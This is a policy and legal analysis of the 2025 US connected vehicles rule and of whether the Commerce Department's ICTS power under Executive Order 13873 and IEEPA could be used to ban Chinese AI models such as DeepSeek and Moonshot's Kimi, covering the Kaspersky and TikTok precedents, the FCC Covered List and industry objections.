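# The 2025 US Connected Vehicles Rule as a Template for Banning Foreign-Adversary AI Software

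## The power to ban foreign technology and its legal limits

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce barred Chinese- and Russian-linked software and hardware from connected cars (cars that exchange data with outside networks). It relied on a power over technology supply chains that President Trump had created in 2019, which is not specific to cars. Can the same power also keep Chinese AI models, such as DeepSeek's or the Kimi series from Moonshot, out of American products and data centres?

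Such a model reaches an American user in one of two ways. The developer can host it on servers in China and let users reach it over the internet, in which case the developer receives whatever they send and can alter the model at any time. Or the developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, modify it and run it on machines in the United States, and American cloud companies can sell access to it. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a 2026 article on US policy towards Chinese models, no data then flows to China and Beijing has no connection through which to manipulate the model. But a ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

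### Executive Order 13873

The power to ban foreign technology comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad, IEEPA lets him prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Many US sanctions programmes also use this law.

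Trump declared such an emergency on 15 May 2019 in Executive Order 13873, which the Federal Register (2019) published two days later. He found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) to carry out hostile cyber operations, including espionage. He saw a threat both in individual purchases and in these technologies "considered as a class", a phrase Commerce later relied on when it banned a whole category at once. Presidents must renew the emergency every year and have done so, most recently with a notice of 11 May 2026.

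The order bans an ICTS transaction only after the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with other agencies, finds that it meets two conditions. The technology must come from a supplier with ties to a foreign adversary, and the transaction must pose one of three kinds of risk.

The rules define their scope broadly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 791.2 Definitions*, ICTS is any hardware, software or service, including cloud computing, whose main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically. A transaction is any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in or use of ICTS, including software updates. In the final version of its procedures, the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), Commerce explained that importation includes electronic transmission. It also explained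 that "dealing in" includes receiving and licensing, because it wanted to reach services that suppliers give away. Commerce declined requests to exempt information in the public domain and to exclude research and testing from "use". It also dropped an earlier threshold of one million users for some products and kept artificial intelligence on its list of technologies open to review.

Under that wording, an American who downloads free Chinese weights has almost certainly taken part in an ICTS transaction, and so has a company that runs them. The remaining requirement, a foreign interest in the property, is easy to meet because Commerce accepts an interest "of any nature whatsoever", and a developer that publishes weights under a licence normally claims rights in them.

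Trump's order defines a foreign adversary as any foreign government or person with a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US national security. Commerce turned this into a list, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 791.4 Determination of foreign adversaries*: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Commerce can change the list with immediate effect and without public comment.

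A supplier other than a government is covered if a foreign adversary owns or controls it, or if it is subject to the adversary's jurisdiction or direction. This may be called the jurisdiction test. A company headquartered in China meets the test wherever it sells, so DeepSeek and Moonshot clearly qualify. A company based elsewhere can also meet it if Chinese persons have the power to decide its important affairs, for instance through a "dominant minority" of the votes.

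Then comes the risk. Commerce must find at least one of these:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on US critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

Neither "undue" nor "unacceptable" has a numerical threshold. Commerce may weigh factors such as the harm's severity, its likelihood, and whether a measure short of a ban would address it.

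### A case against one company

Commerce's regulations are in Part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. A case against a single supplier runs as follows:

1. Commerce opens a review, on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency. It can subpoena documents and witnesses.
2. It assesses whether the technology is in a listed category, whether the supplier meets the jurisdiction test and whether the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Other agencies get 21 days to comment, but they cannot veto the next step.
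3. It writes an Initial Determination that proposes a ban or mitigation measures, gives the agencies at least another 21 days' notice, and serves the document on the company.
4. The company has 30 days to contest the findings or offer safeguards, and Commerce can allow up to 30 more. The company has no right to see the government information behind the case.
5. Commerce seeks the other agencies' agreement, and may treat 14 days of silence as consent. It then issues a Final Determination: a ban, a clearance, or permission with conditions. It has 180 days from serving the Initial Determination, unless the Secretary decides in writing to take longer.

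The Secretary can depart from these steps where following them would probably cause unusual and extraordinary harm to national security. Anyone who breaks a ban faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Commerce first imposed a ban by this route in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) shows that a case can take almost three years. The Justice Department referred the company in August 2021. Commerce sent a subpoena in May 2022, served its Initial Determination in October 2023, received Kaspersky's written defence in January 2024 and signed the ban on 14 June.

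Commerce based its findings on Russian law and the way antivirus software works. Russian law requires companies under Russian jurisdiction to help the intelligence services, including the FSB, and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and so has access to everything on the device. The Russian government could therefore make Kaspersky copy Americans' files, send malicious code in an update, or withhold protective updates from a chosen target. Commerce did not rest the ban on proof that any of this had happened, and how well the product caught viruses did not matter to its decision. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations, but Commerce answered that engineers in Russia would still have access to the systems.

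The ban came in two stages. From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans for its cybersecurity or antivirus products. From 29 September it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its data-collecting security network in the United States. From that date, too, nobody could resell the software, license it for resale or build it into other products. Commerce exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and threat reports where these were purely informational or educational. According to International Trade Insights, the company announced it would begin closing its US operations on 20 July.

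A hosted Chinese AI model resembles Kaspersky's product fairly closely, because a company that its government can compel has a live connection to American users and their data. Open weights on an American server lack that connection. They also don't depend on updates from the company. The Kaspersky ban was effective because antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working as before.

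### A class rule

A class rule bans a whole category of transactions, regardless of which company is the supplier. Trump's order authorises Commerce to set criteria for banning particular technologies or market participants as a category. The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule on connected vehicles, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), cites this clause as its basis.

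The procedure is notice and comment, the usual way US agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, considers them and publishes a final text. For cars, BIS held an extra round of comments before making its proposal. On 1 March 2024 it published 35 questions and named six vehicle systems it might regulate. Commenters sent 57 submissions, generally urging BIS to regulate less and allow more time. Its proposal of 26 September covered two systems, and after another round of comments it published the final rule on 16 January 2025.

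The rulemaking took ten and a half months, far less than the case against Kaspersky. In a company case, Commerce has to build a file on one supplier, and the resulting ban does not cover a competitor founded the next year. With a class rule, Commerce makes the risk finding once for the whole category, and the ban covers a new Chinese supplier from its first sale. But a class rule requires a definition of the category. For cars, BIS could point to physical systems with known functions, while "AI model" has no such obvious boundary.

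### The informational materials exemption

The main legal limit is in IEEPA itself, which gives the President no authority to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's open-ended list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds. *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, a December 2020 opinion by Judge Carl Nichols in Washington (text on FindLaw), includes the history. Congress added the exemption in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and in 1994 extended it to new media such as CD-ROMs, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". A 1977 clause also protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

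TikTok, the video app of the Beijing company ByteDance, invoked the exemption against US restrictions in 2020. That August, before the Part 791 procedures existed, Trump ordered Commerce to identify transactions with ByteDance to prohibit, under the emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873. In September, Commerce published five prohibitions on business dealings, which barred American companies from offering the app in their stores, hosting it, delivering its content, carrying its traffic or using its code in other software. Users could in theory go on exchanging videos. Two federal judges blocked all five prohibitions before they took effect, using different reasoning, as Jeydel and Egan (2021) explained in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*.

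Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania, who ruled first, focused on the prohibitions' effect. Because Congress had included the word "indirectly" in the statute, a ban on business dealings could still be a ban on information if that was its result. These prohibitions would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing material with one another and with over 600 million users abroad. She accepted that a regulation may burden information tangentially without violating the exemption, but found that the burden here was more than tangential.

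Nichols reasoned that regulating something indirectly means acting on one thing in order to control another, so a court has to ask what the government was trying to control. It should look for the answer in the documents behind the decision, regardless of what the government's lawyers argue afterwards. He took this approach from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 case in which a man who wanted to import political posters challenged limits on travel to Cuba. The appeals court upheld the limits because their aim was to deny Cuba hard currency. The TikTok documents gave two aims: to keep Americans' data from China, and to keep Chinese Communist Party propaganda from Americans. Commerce's memorandum described the data as including text, images, video and audio, so informational materials were among the targets.

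In his example, the government might lawfully shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its papers, but it could not use IEEPA to shut the newspaper down in order to stop its reporting, even by forbidding firms to sell it ink.

Nichols also found that the prohibitions probably breached the clause on personal communications, and that Commerce had acted arbitrarily. Its memorandum named a sale of TikTok by ByteDance as a way to remove the danger, yet the ban would have taken effect even if the sale went through. This second fault matters to anyone drafting a new rule, because it does not depend on the type of product.

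The government appealed, arguing that its real concern was metadata, such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that users could post the same videos elsewhere. No appeals court decided the matter, because President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021. Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, which depend on who is likely to win, and they do not bind other courts. They are still the closest judicial guidance on how the exemption limits this power.

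A court would judge an AI rule differently under the two approaches. If it follows Nichols, much depends on the reasons Commerce puts on record. Commerce could safely cite espionage and sabotage, but not propaganda. This is a problem for part of the case against Chinese models, because Just Security counts their repetition of Communist Party talking points among the dangers and would have the government measure ideological alignment as part of the evidence for restrictions. If the court follows Beetlestone, a carefully worded record helps much less, because the court would ask what Americans can no longer send or receive. Either way, the challenger must first show that the banned thing carries or consists of information in the statute's sense, which was undisputed for TikTok videos but is an open question for model weights.

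In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court separated the power to regulate imports from the power to tax them. Because a ban on transactions is not a tax, the decision does not change the government's power to ban foreign technology under IEEPA.

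## What the connected vehicles rule bans and how it has worked

BIS published the final connected vehicles rule on 16 January 2025, after notices in March and September 2024. The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, but its bans start later to give carmakers time to change suppliers. It applies to China and Russia, two of the six foreign adversaries on Commerce's list.

BIS regulates two parts of a car. The vehicle connectivity system (VCS) is the hardware and software that link the car to outside networks. The automated driving system (ADS) drives the car without a human driver. BIS calls the software in both "covered software".

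| What BIS bans | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Importing VCS hardware from a supplier with Chinese or Russian ties | Hardware importers | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |
| Importing or selling cars that contain covered software from such a supplier | Carmakers and car importers | Model year 2027 |
| Selling cars with any VCS hardware or covered software, whoever made it | Carmakers that themselves have Chinese or Russian ties | Model year 2027 |

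The rule covers vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), including motorcycles and most passenger cars. BIS planned a separate rule for heavier trucks and buses.

### The risk finding

To use its power, BIS had to find an undue or unacceptable risk. It argued in the Federal Register that the technology has weaknesses and that some governments are able to exploit them.

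The vehicle connectivity system (VCS) collects and transmits data from the car's sensors, such as the car's location and the driver's voice. A supplier that controls it could copy the data or send malicious code into the car. The automated driving system (ADS) is connected to the internal network that runs the brakes, engine and doors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of an update that makes a moving car open its door.

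BIS inferred two main dangers from this. The first is data extraction, because cars could reveal the layout of infrastructure or the movements of police and military fleets. The second is remote manipulation, such as disabling many cars at once to block major roads.

BIS then argued that China and Russia could make suppliers cooperate. Chinese security laws require companies to assist the state and often forbid them from disclosing its requests. Companies must also report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, so the state accumulates knowledge of unpatched flaws. BIS cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had entered American critical infrastructure networks. For Russia, it cited the Kaspersky case and the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence used a software update to reach more than 18,000 users.

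None of this shows that either government has sabotaged an American car through a supplier. One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. BIS accepted that many of the risks were "forward-looking" and said it wanted to act before anyone exploited them. It has more concrete evidence about data. One Chinese carmaker operating in the United States discloses in its privacy policy that it may transfer personal data to its headquarters in China. The case against Russia is weaker because it depends on Russian government plans and growth forecasts for an industry that most foreign carmakers left in 2022.

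### The covered technology

A component belongs to the VCS if it "directly enables" radio communication above 450 megahertz, which includes mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. BIS had proposed "supports", but commenters complained that this could include almost anything connected to the system. The final definition excludes components used only for sensing, for unlocking the car with certain key fobs, for one-way reception such as GPS and radio, or for supplying power. It also excludes phones paired with the car.

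A system counts as an ADS only if it can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. This covers levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of automation and excludes ordinary driver assistance, such as lane-keeping. BIS banned only the software of these systems. It reasoned that most of their hardware has no outside connection of its own, and that banning so many different parts would disrupt supply chains too much to justify the gain in security. It therefore left out lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use, although it agreed that Chinese lidar might be a threat.

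Automated driving software is a form of AI. BIS noted that leading systems can include a neural network, that a carmaker buying one probably does not know all the data used to train it, and that no single line of code determines how the car reacts. BIS considers such software vulnerable to poisoned data because of this opacity. The rule therefore already bans one class of Chinese and Russian AI. It defines that class by what the software does, so BIS did not have to define AI.

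The rule covers applications, operating systems and the "middleware" between them if they run on the system's primary processor. It sets no minimum amount of Chinese code, so if a Chinese company wrote one module of an ADS package, BIS treats the whole package as Chinese. Commenters asked for a threshold, but BIS feared that companies would add code to push the Chinese share below it. BIS also saw no workable way to measure that share, since code can be counted in bits, lines, commands or libraries.

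For the ban to apply, there must also be a foreign interest in the software, because IEEPA requires one. A licence, a contract to supply updates or a share of the profits is enough, but a foreigner's work on the code alone is not. Commenters wanted carmakers to be allowed to use Chinese software if they bought it outright, but BIS promised only to consider such purchases case by case.

BIS read the informational materials exemption as protecting only "expressive material", meaning works that communicate ideas, and argued that location data and diagnostic reports are functional rather than expressive. It added that the rule does not restrict the sharing of technical designs. A court could disagree with the agency's interpretation.

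### Firmware, open-source software and older code

BIS excluded three kinds of software that would otherwise have met the definition.

Firmware is software written for a particular device, whose main purpose is "directly controlling, configuring, and communicating with that hardware device". BIS admitted that firmware carries similar risks. But firmware usually comes installed in the hardware, so banning it would in effect have banned the hardware too, years before the hardware ban was due to start.

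Open-source software is exempt if its human-readable source code is "available in its entirety" and users are free to study, change and share the software. The exemption ends if someone has "modified [it] for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared" the result. Connecting to an open-source product through its programming interface, or customising it as its licence allows, does not count as such a modification. Software with Chinese or Russian contributors can still qualify. BIS said it was poorly placed to judge individual contributors and relied instead on anyone being able to inspect the code.

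BIS took most of this definition from a 2019 defence law and added the words "in its entirety" because of AI. It explained that language models and neural networks do not qualify if their developers call them open source but withhold part of the source code or training data. The definition itself mentions only source code, not training data.

The exclusion for older code has two conditions:

- a supplier must have designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software component before 17 March 2026;
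- after that date, no entity with ties to a foreign adversary may have "maintained, augmented, or otherwise altered" it.

A carmaker can thus keep a Chinese software component from 2024, but the Chinese company that wrote it can no longer fix it. BIS wanted to give companies time to transfer the rights and maintenance work to teams elsewhere. It refused a similar exclusion for old hardware designs, which could stay on the road for decades and have flaws that are harder to find and correct.

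The rule's ban applies to cars of model year 2027 and later, and the rule uses 17 March 2026 to separate old code from new. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) instead presents that date as the day the software requirements began to apply.

### The jurisdiction test

BIS used the general ICTS test for Chinese or Russian ties and added dozens of worked examples. In one, a company has eight directors, three of them Chinese citizens, and needs a 75 per cent majority for any significant decision. The three hold 37.5 per cent of the votes and can block any such decision, so BIS treats the company as controlled by China. In another, the Chinese government owns 1 per cent of a company, but its special share allows it to appoint a director and veto major decisions, so BIS treats this company as controlled by China too.

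Location matters as well as ownership. An American company's wholly owned subsidiary in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, even though the parent is not. If the subsidiary writes covered software, the parent generally can't sell cars containing it without permission. Engineers who are Chinese citizens can work on the software in Germany or California if their employer has no disqualifying ties, because citizenship alone doesn't trigger the ban.

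Commenters asked for a numerical ownership threshold, citing other federal programmes that used 50 or 25 per cent. BIS replied that a company could rearrange its shares to stay below the threshold while China kept control. Bills in Congress would add ownership thresholds. If a threshold replaced the present test instead of supplementing it, the rule would miss a company controlled through a 1 per cent special share.

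### Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control

The rule is stricter for a carmaker that itself meets the jurisdiction test. Such a company may not sell a car with any VCS hardware or covered software, even if it builds the car in the United States and buys all those parts from American suppliers. Since nearly every new car has some wireless connection, the company cannot sell new passenger cars in the United States without permission. It also may not run a robotaxi service.

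BIS justified this by the access a manufacturer has to its cars. Suppliers build parts to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer controls every system in the car until the sale, with little outside oversight. *Connected Vehicles*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's overview of the rule, describes the supply of connected vehicles by Chinese or Russian companies as an unacceptable risk in itself.

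The ban covers Volvo Cars and Polestar because the Chinese group Geely controls them, even though both are Swedish brands and Volvo has a factory in South Carolina. They need BIS's permission to sell cars from model year 2027 onward.

### Authorizations

BIS can permit otherwise banned transactions. A general authorization covers a whole category, and a company that qualifies usually need not notify BIS. In the final rule, BIS planned such authorizations for:

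- manufacturers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles a year;
- vehicles that use public roads on fewer than 30 days a year;
- display, testing and research;
- repair, alteration and off-road competition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues general authorizations on its website and in the Federal Register instead of writing them into the rule, so that it can change them without a new rulemaking. It had issued three when Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg published *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*. Companies under Chinese or Russian control can't use them.

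Anyone else must apply for a specific authorization and wait for a decision before going ahead. BIS aims to decide within 90 days but can take longer. It considers how well the applicant can keep the Chinese or Russian government out of the design and supply of the system, and it may impose conditions such as software checks, outside audits or limits on who has access. Approval normally lasts at least one model year. A refused applicant has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS.

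Carmakers had asked for one to six more years before the bans began. They usually redesign a model only every four to six years, so a ban can take effect while a design is still in production. BIS kept its dates but said it would consider temporary authorizations for companies that could show they were moving towards compliance. It also allowed imports of banned hardware to repair cars from before model year 2030.

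### Compliance and penalties

A carmaker whose software involves any foreign interest, even a German or Japanese one, must file a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells cars of a new model year. Hardware importers must file one too. The company certifies that it has investigated its supply chain and that no supplier with Chinese or Russian ties designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software or hardware. If nothing has changed the next year, it can confirm the earlier declaration. It need not file if the only foreign interest is in open-source or older code, or consists of foreign shareholdings that give no influence over the company.

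Tracing where code came from is the difficult part. BIS found that carmakers generally knew their direct suppliers but knew much less about those suppliers' own suppliers, and that few knew their software supply chains in detail. It first proposed that carmakers submit a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and where each came from. Suppliers objected that this would expose trade secrets to their customers and the government. Under the final rule, a carmaker instead keeps its evidence for ten years and provides it on request. The evidence can be a bill of materials, statements from suppliers or an outside assessment. Suppliers can send confidential documents directly to BIS.

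This arrangement is cheaper, but BIS normally sees only the carmaker's certificate. To discourage carelessness, BIS defined a "knowing" violation to include cases where a company was aware of a high probability that a part was Chinese or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that discovers an honest mistake has 60 days to correct its declaration. A company unsure about a planned transaction can ask for an advisory opinion, which BIS aims to give within 60 days.

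BIS estimated that each company would spend between $56,671 and $77,055 on reading the rule and checking its supply chain for the first time, and between $24,200 and $48,400 each year after that. Its original estimate of the initial cost was $30,964 to $38,554, which commenters had called too low. These figures cover checking and paperwork but not the expense of replacing a Chinese supplier.

The maximum civil penalty was $368,136 per violation when BIS published the rule, and the maximum criminal fine was $1 million. Carmakers and importers are liable for violations. Dealers have no new duties, and BIS decided against regulating suppliers directly because there are so many of them.

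### Carmakers in 2026

The rule can apply even to software developed in the United States. Ford develops the Lincoln Nautilus's software there but has it installed in China, where it builds the car. Vimal (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that Ford had applied to Commerce for permission to keep importing the car. Ford applied because the rule covers software "supplied" by Chinese companies, and BIS's examples count a company that installs software in a car as supplying it, even if another company wrote it. Ford expected to begin importing the 2027 model in January, according to MarkLines' *Ford seeks U.S. software approval to continue importing China-built vehicles*.

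General Motors also needs authorization to keep selling its Chinese-built Buick Envision in the United States, according to the Miami Herald's *Ford Needs U.S. Approval To Keep Selling Its China-Built Lincoln Nautilus*. GM plans to move production to the United States. That would solve the problem of software being installed in China, but GM would still have to check who wrote the code. CBT News' *Ford seeks federal approval to keep selling China-built Lincoln Nautilus in U.S* reported that carmakers and suppliers were speeding up efforts to depend less on China.

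Outsiders can't easily judge how strict BIS is, because it does not publish the specific authorizations it grants. The public learns of an application or approval mainly when the company chooses to disclose it.

### The charge of protectionism

Critics could cite the rule itself as evidence of protectionism. Its risk finding discusses Chinese subsidies, China's share of world passenger-car production (nearly 33 per cent in 2023) and the possibility that Chinese companies will build cars in Mexico and export them north on favourable trade terms, all of which are common complaints in trade disputes. The ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers also protects American manufacturers from some of their strongest competitors. One commenter told BIS to avoid the "politicization" of technical questions and to drop every ban aimed at China.

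BIS answered that it had acted "strictly on national security grounds". According to the agency, China's growing market share matters because each additional Chinese part or car is another possible point of access.

Several of its choices support this. The software ban also burdens American companies, as Ford's application shows. Carmakers can still buy from Europe, Japan or Korea, so the rule does not reserve the market for American suppliers. One commenter argued that banning ADS hardware would encourage companies to make it in the United States, but BIS declined to ban it because most of that hardware has no outside connection.

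The ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers is harder to separate from trade policy, because it applies even when every regulated part comes from a trusted supplier. BIS's point about the manufacturer's access is a valid security reason. But a car that such a company builds in America with American software presents less risk than one designed and built in China, and the rule treats them the same unless BIS grants an authorization. Whether a Chinese-controlled carmaker can get an authorization by adopting strong safeguards is therefore a good test of BIS's motives, but outsiders can't apply it while the decisions stay secret.

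## Who has proposed an AI version and what became of it

The Commerce Department has not published any rule against Chinese AI models. Its officials reportedly drafted some in 2025, but others in the Trump administration stopped the drafts. The most detailed public proposal to copy the vehicles rule came from a former State Department official in August 2026. Most other measures Washington has discussed rely on different powers.

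### Early forecasts and warnings

Before Commerce issued the rule, the research firm Rhodium Group called the department's investigation of connected cars an important precedent for other connected systems, including large language models, farm technology and cloud computing. This was a forecast, and Rhodium did not propose a rule.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more worried about the precedent. Its paper *America Needs Clear Standards for China Tech Decoupling*, published in October 2024, a month after BIS proposed the vehicles rule, accepted that Beijing could use cars for surveillance or even hijack them. But it compared the power to ban Chinese technology to "a loaded gun", and objected to banning one app or product category after another without "limiting principles" to determine which Chinese technologies the United States can tolerate.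 It argued that businesses could not tell which product would be next, and that Beijing would gain a pretext for arbitrary restrictions on the $154 billion of goods that Americans sell to China.

According to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026), Commerce's ICTS office listed 16 broad technology areas as possible further targets in 2024, including robotics and advanced cloud services. On the first day of his second term, Trump told Commerce to consider extending ICTS controls to "additional connected products".

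### The draft rules of 2025

Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models within the administration in summer 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published a year later. The drafts used the department's "authorities to secure domestic supply chains". That describes the ICTS power, although Axios did not name it. The administration considered three other measures that year:

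- adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations to which US exports need a licence;
- an official warning about Chinese labs from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office;
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. The only official Axios named was Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had left by July 2026.

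All of this comes from unnamed people, and only one of them described the draft rules. The White House and Commerce did not comment. Axios did not report whether the drafts would have banned a whole category, as the vehicles rule does, or named companies, as Commerce did with Kaspersky. If that source is right, some Commerce officials believed the ICTS power could reach open-source models. But a drafter has no wording to borrow from the episode.

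An Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed organisation, while downloading a model is an import. Axios therefore overstated the list's effect when it wrote that a designation would effectively cut off American access to a lab's models. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) is already on the list, yet Just Security pointed out that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. A listing may still deter American companies from working closely with a developer, since they could need a licence to send it technology.

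### The freeze of February 2026

A second obstacle was the trade truce that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in October 2025. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) summarised a Reuters report of 12 February that the administration had shelved several technology measures before a planned April summit. The full Reuters report, carried by The Standard, listed restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centres and bans on Chinese electric trucks and buses, TP-Link routers and the US businesses of three Chinese telecoms companies.

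The truck and bus measure was apparently BIS's planned companion to the vehicles rule. If so, the administration was unwilling to extend the rule even to larger vehicles, a much smaller step than extending it to AI.

Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, had delayed the measures for much of 2025 because he wanted approval from the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. After the truce, leaders told the ICTS staff to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January 2026, Commerce removed the head of the ICTS office. The department said it was actively using its powers against foreign technology threats.

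Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, complained that the United States was letting Beijing gain new leverage over data centres and AI while trying to escape China's existing leverage over rare earths, the minerals used in much electronics. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, found the freeze unsurprising, because China regards an end to new technology restrictions as part of stabilising relations and can retaliate by withholding those minerals.

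Officials dropped the drafts against AI models before the freeze that Reuters reported, because they feared harming American innovation. The freeze covered other measures and was meant to avoid antagonising Beijing. Anyone who wants an AI rule must overcome both objections.

### The FCC takes the lead

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and radio equipment, has meanwhile become the more active agency. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Manufacturers cannot get the FCC authorization they need to sell new models of listed equipment in the United States. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July.

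After the router decision, Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) concluded that the administration had begun using the Covered List instead of Commerce's ICTS power. Law360 made the same argument in August. The ICTS office had been considering its own rules on inverters and robots but had imposed no new restrictions since Trump's return, though it continued to carry out the vehicles rule.

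*Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the FCC is an attractive route. Most electronic devices emit some radio energy and so need FCC authorization. Once security agencies have made a finding, the FCC usually updates its list on the next business day, without reconsidering the threat. It can exempt trusted products, and companies may have to appeal within the FCC before they can go to court.

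The FCC's power doesn't help much with AI models, because it depends on radio emissions and a model is a file of numbers. The FCC could restrict hardware in data centres, and Goel and colleagues noted a Reuters report that the administration was considering this for optical transceivers, the parts that send data through fibre-optic cables. But a data centre with only approved hardware could still run a Chinese model. Unlike the vehicles rule, the FCC's recent categories also cover equipment made in any foreign country, including allies.

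Law360 suggested that lawsuits and industry resistance could weaken the FCC and return the work to Commerce, which has broader legal authority. Commerce would first have to recover from the departure of many senior BIS staff.

### Kimi K3 reopens the debate

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that three independent rankings placed it first, second and third. It was also much cheaper than comparable American models.

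Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning that it trained a model on Fable 5's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Moonshot denied distilling other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much influence on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

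Even if the accusation is true, it is a weak basis for the risk finding that an ICTS rule needs. Distillation harms the company that made the original model, but it does not make the copy dangerous to its users. The same Just Security article said that using national security law to protect one company's intellectual property would be an abuse of that law. It recommended a complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property rights.

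Officials also floated a new emergency declaration under IEEPA to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models. Commerce would not need one for an ICTS rule, because the 2019 emergency is still in force. Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again now that its leading opponents had left the White House. But a White House official called such reports "baseless speculation" and said there had been no serious discussion of a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

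Some who wanted restrictions did not ask for an ICTS rule. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick, whose department can issue one, asking instead for strict export controls on chips, support for American open models and a ban on all government contractors using Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). The Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek. In June it had added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies (Holland & Knight, 2026). A ban on the department buying from listed companies took effect within a month.

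Procurement rules avoid many of the difficulties of an ICTS ban because the government is only choosing what it and its contractors use, but they don't cover most of the private market. However, one of Axios' sources expected procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure to drive American companies away from Chinese models more slowly but more durably than a ban would.

### The industry's objections

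Two groups of companies wrote open letters within days of each other. The Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 startups, sent the first to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on 22 July and explicitly discussed the Chinese models. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes the startups' request for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". They argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading and would force young companies to buy more expensive services from Anthropic and OpenAI. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". The association was willing to accept targeted safeguards.

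On 24 July a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a broader defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which does not mention China. The signatories argued that open models let companies control their own data, avoid dependence on one provider and save expensive frontier models for the hardest tasks. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

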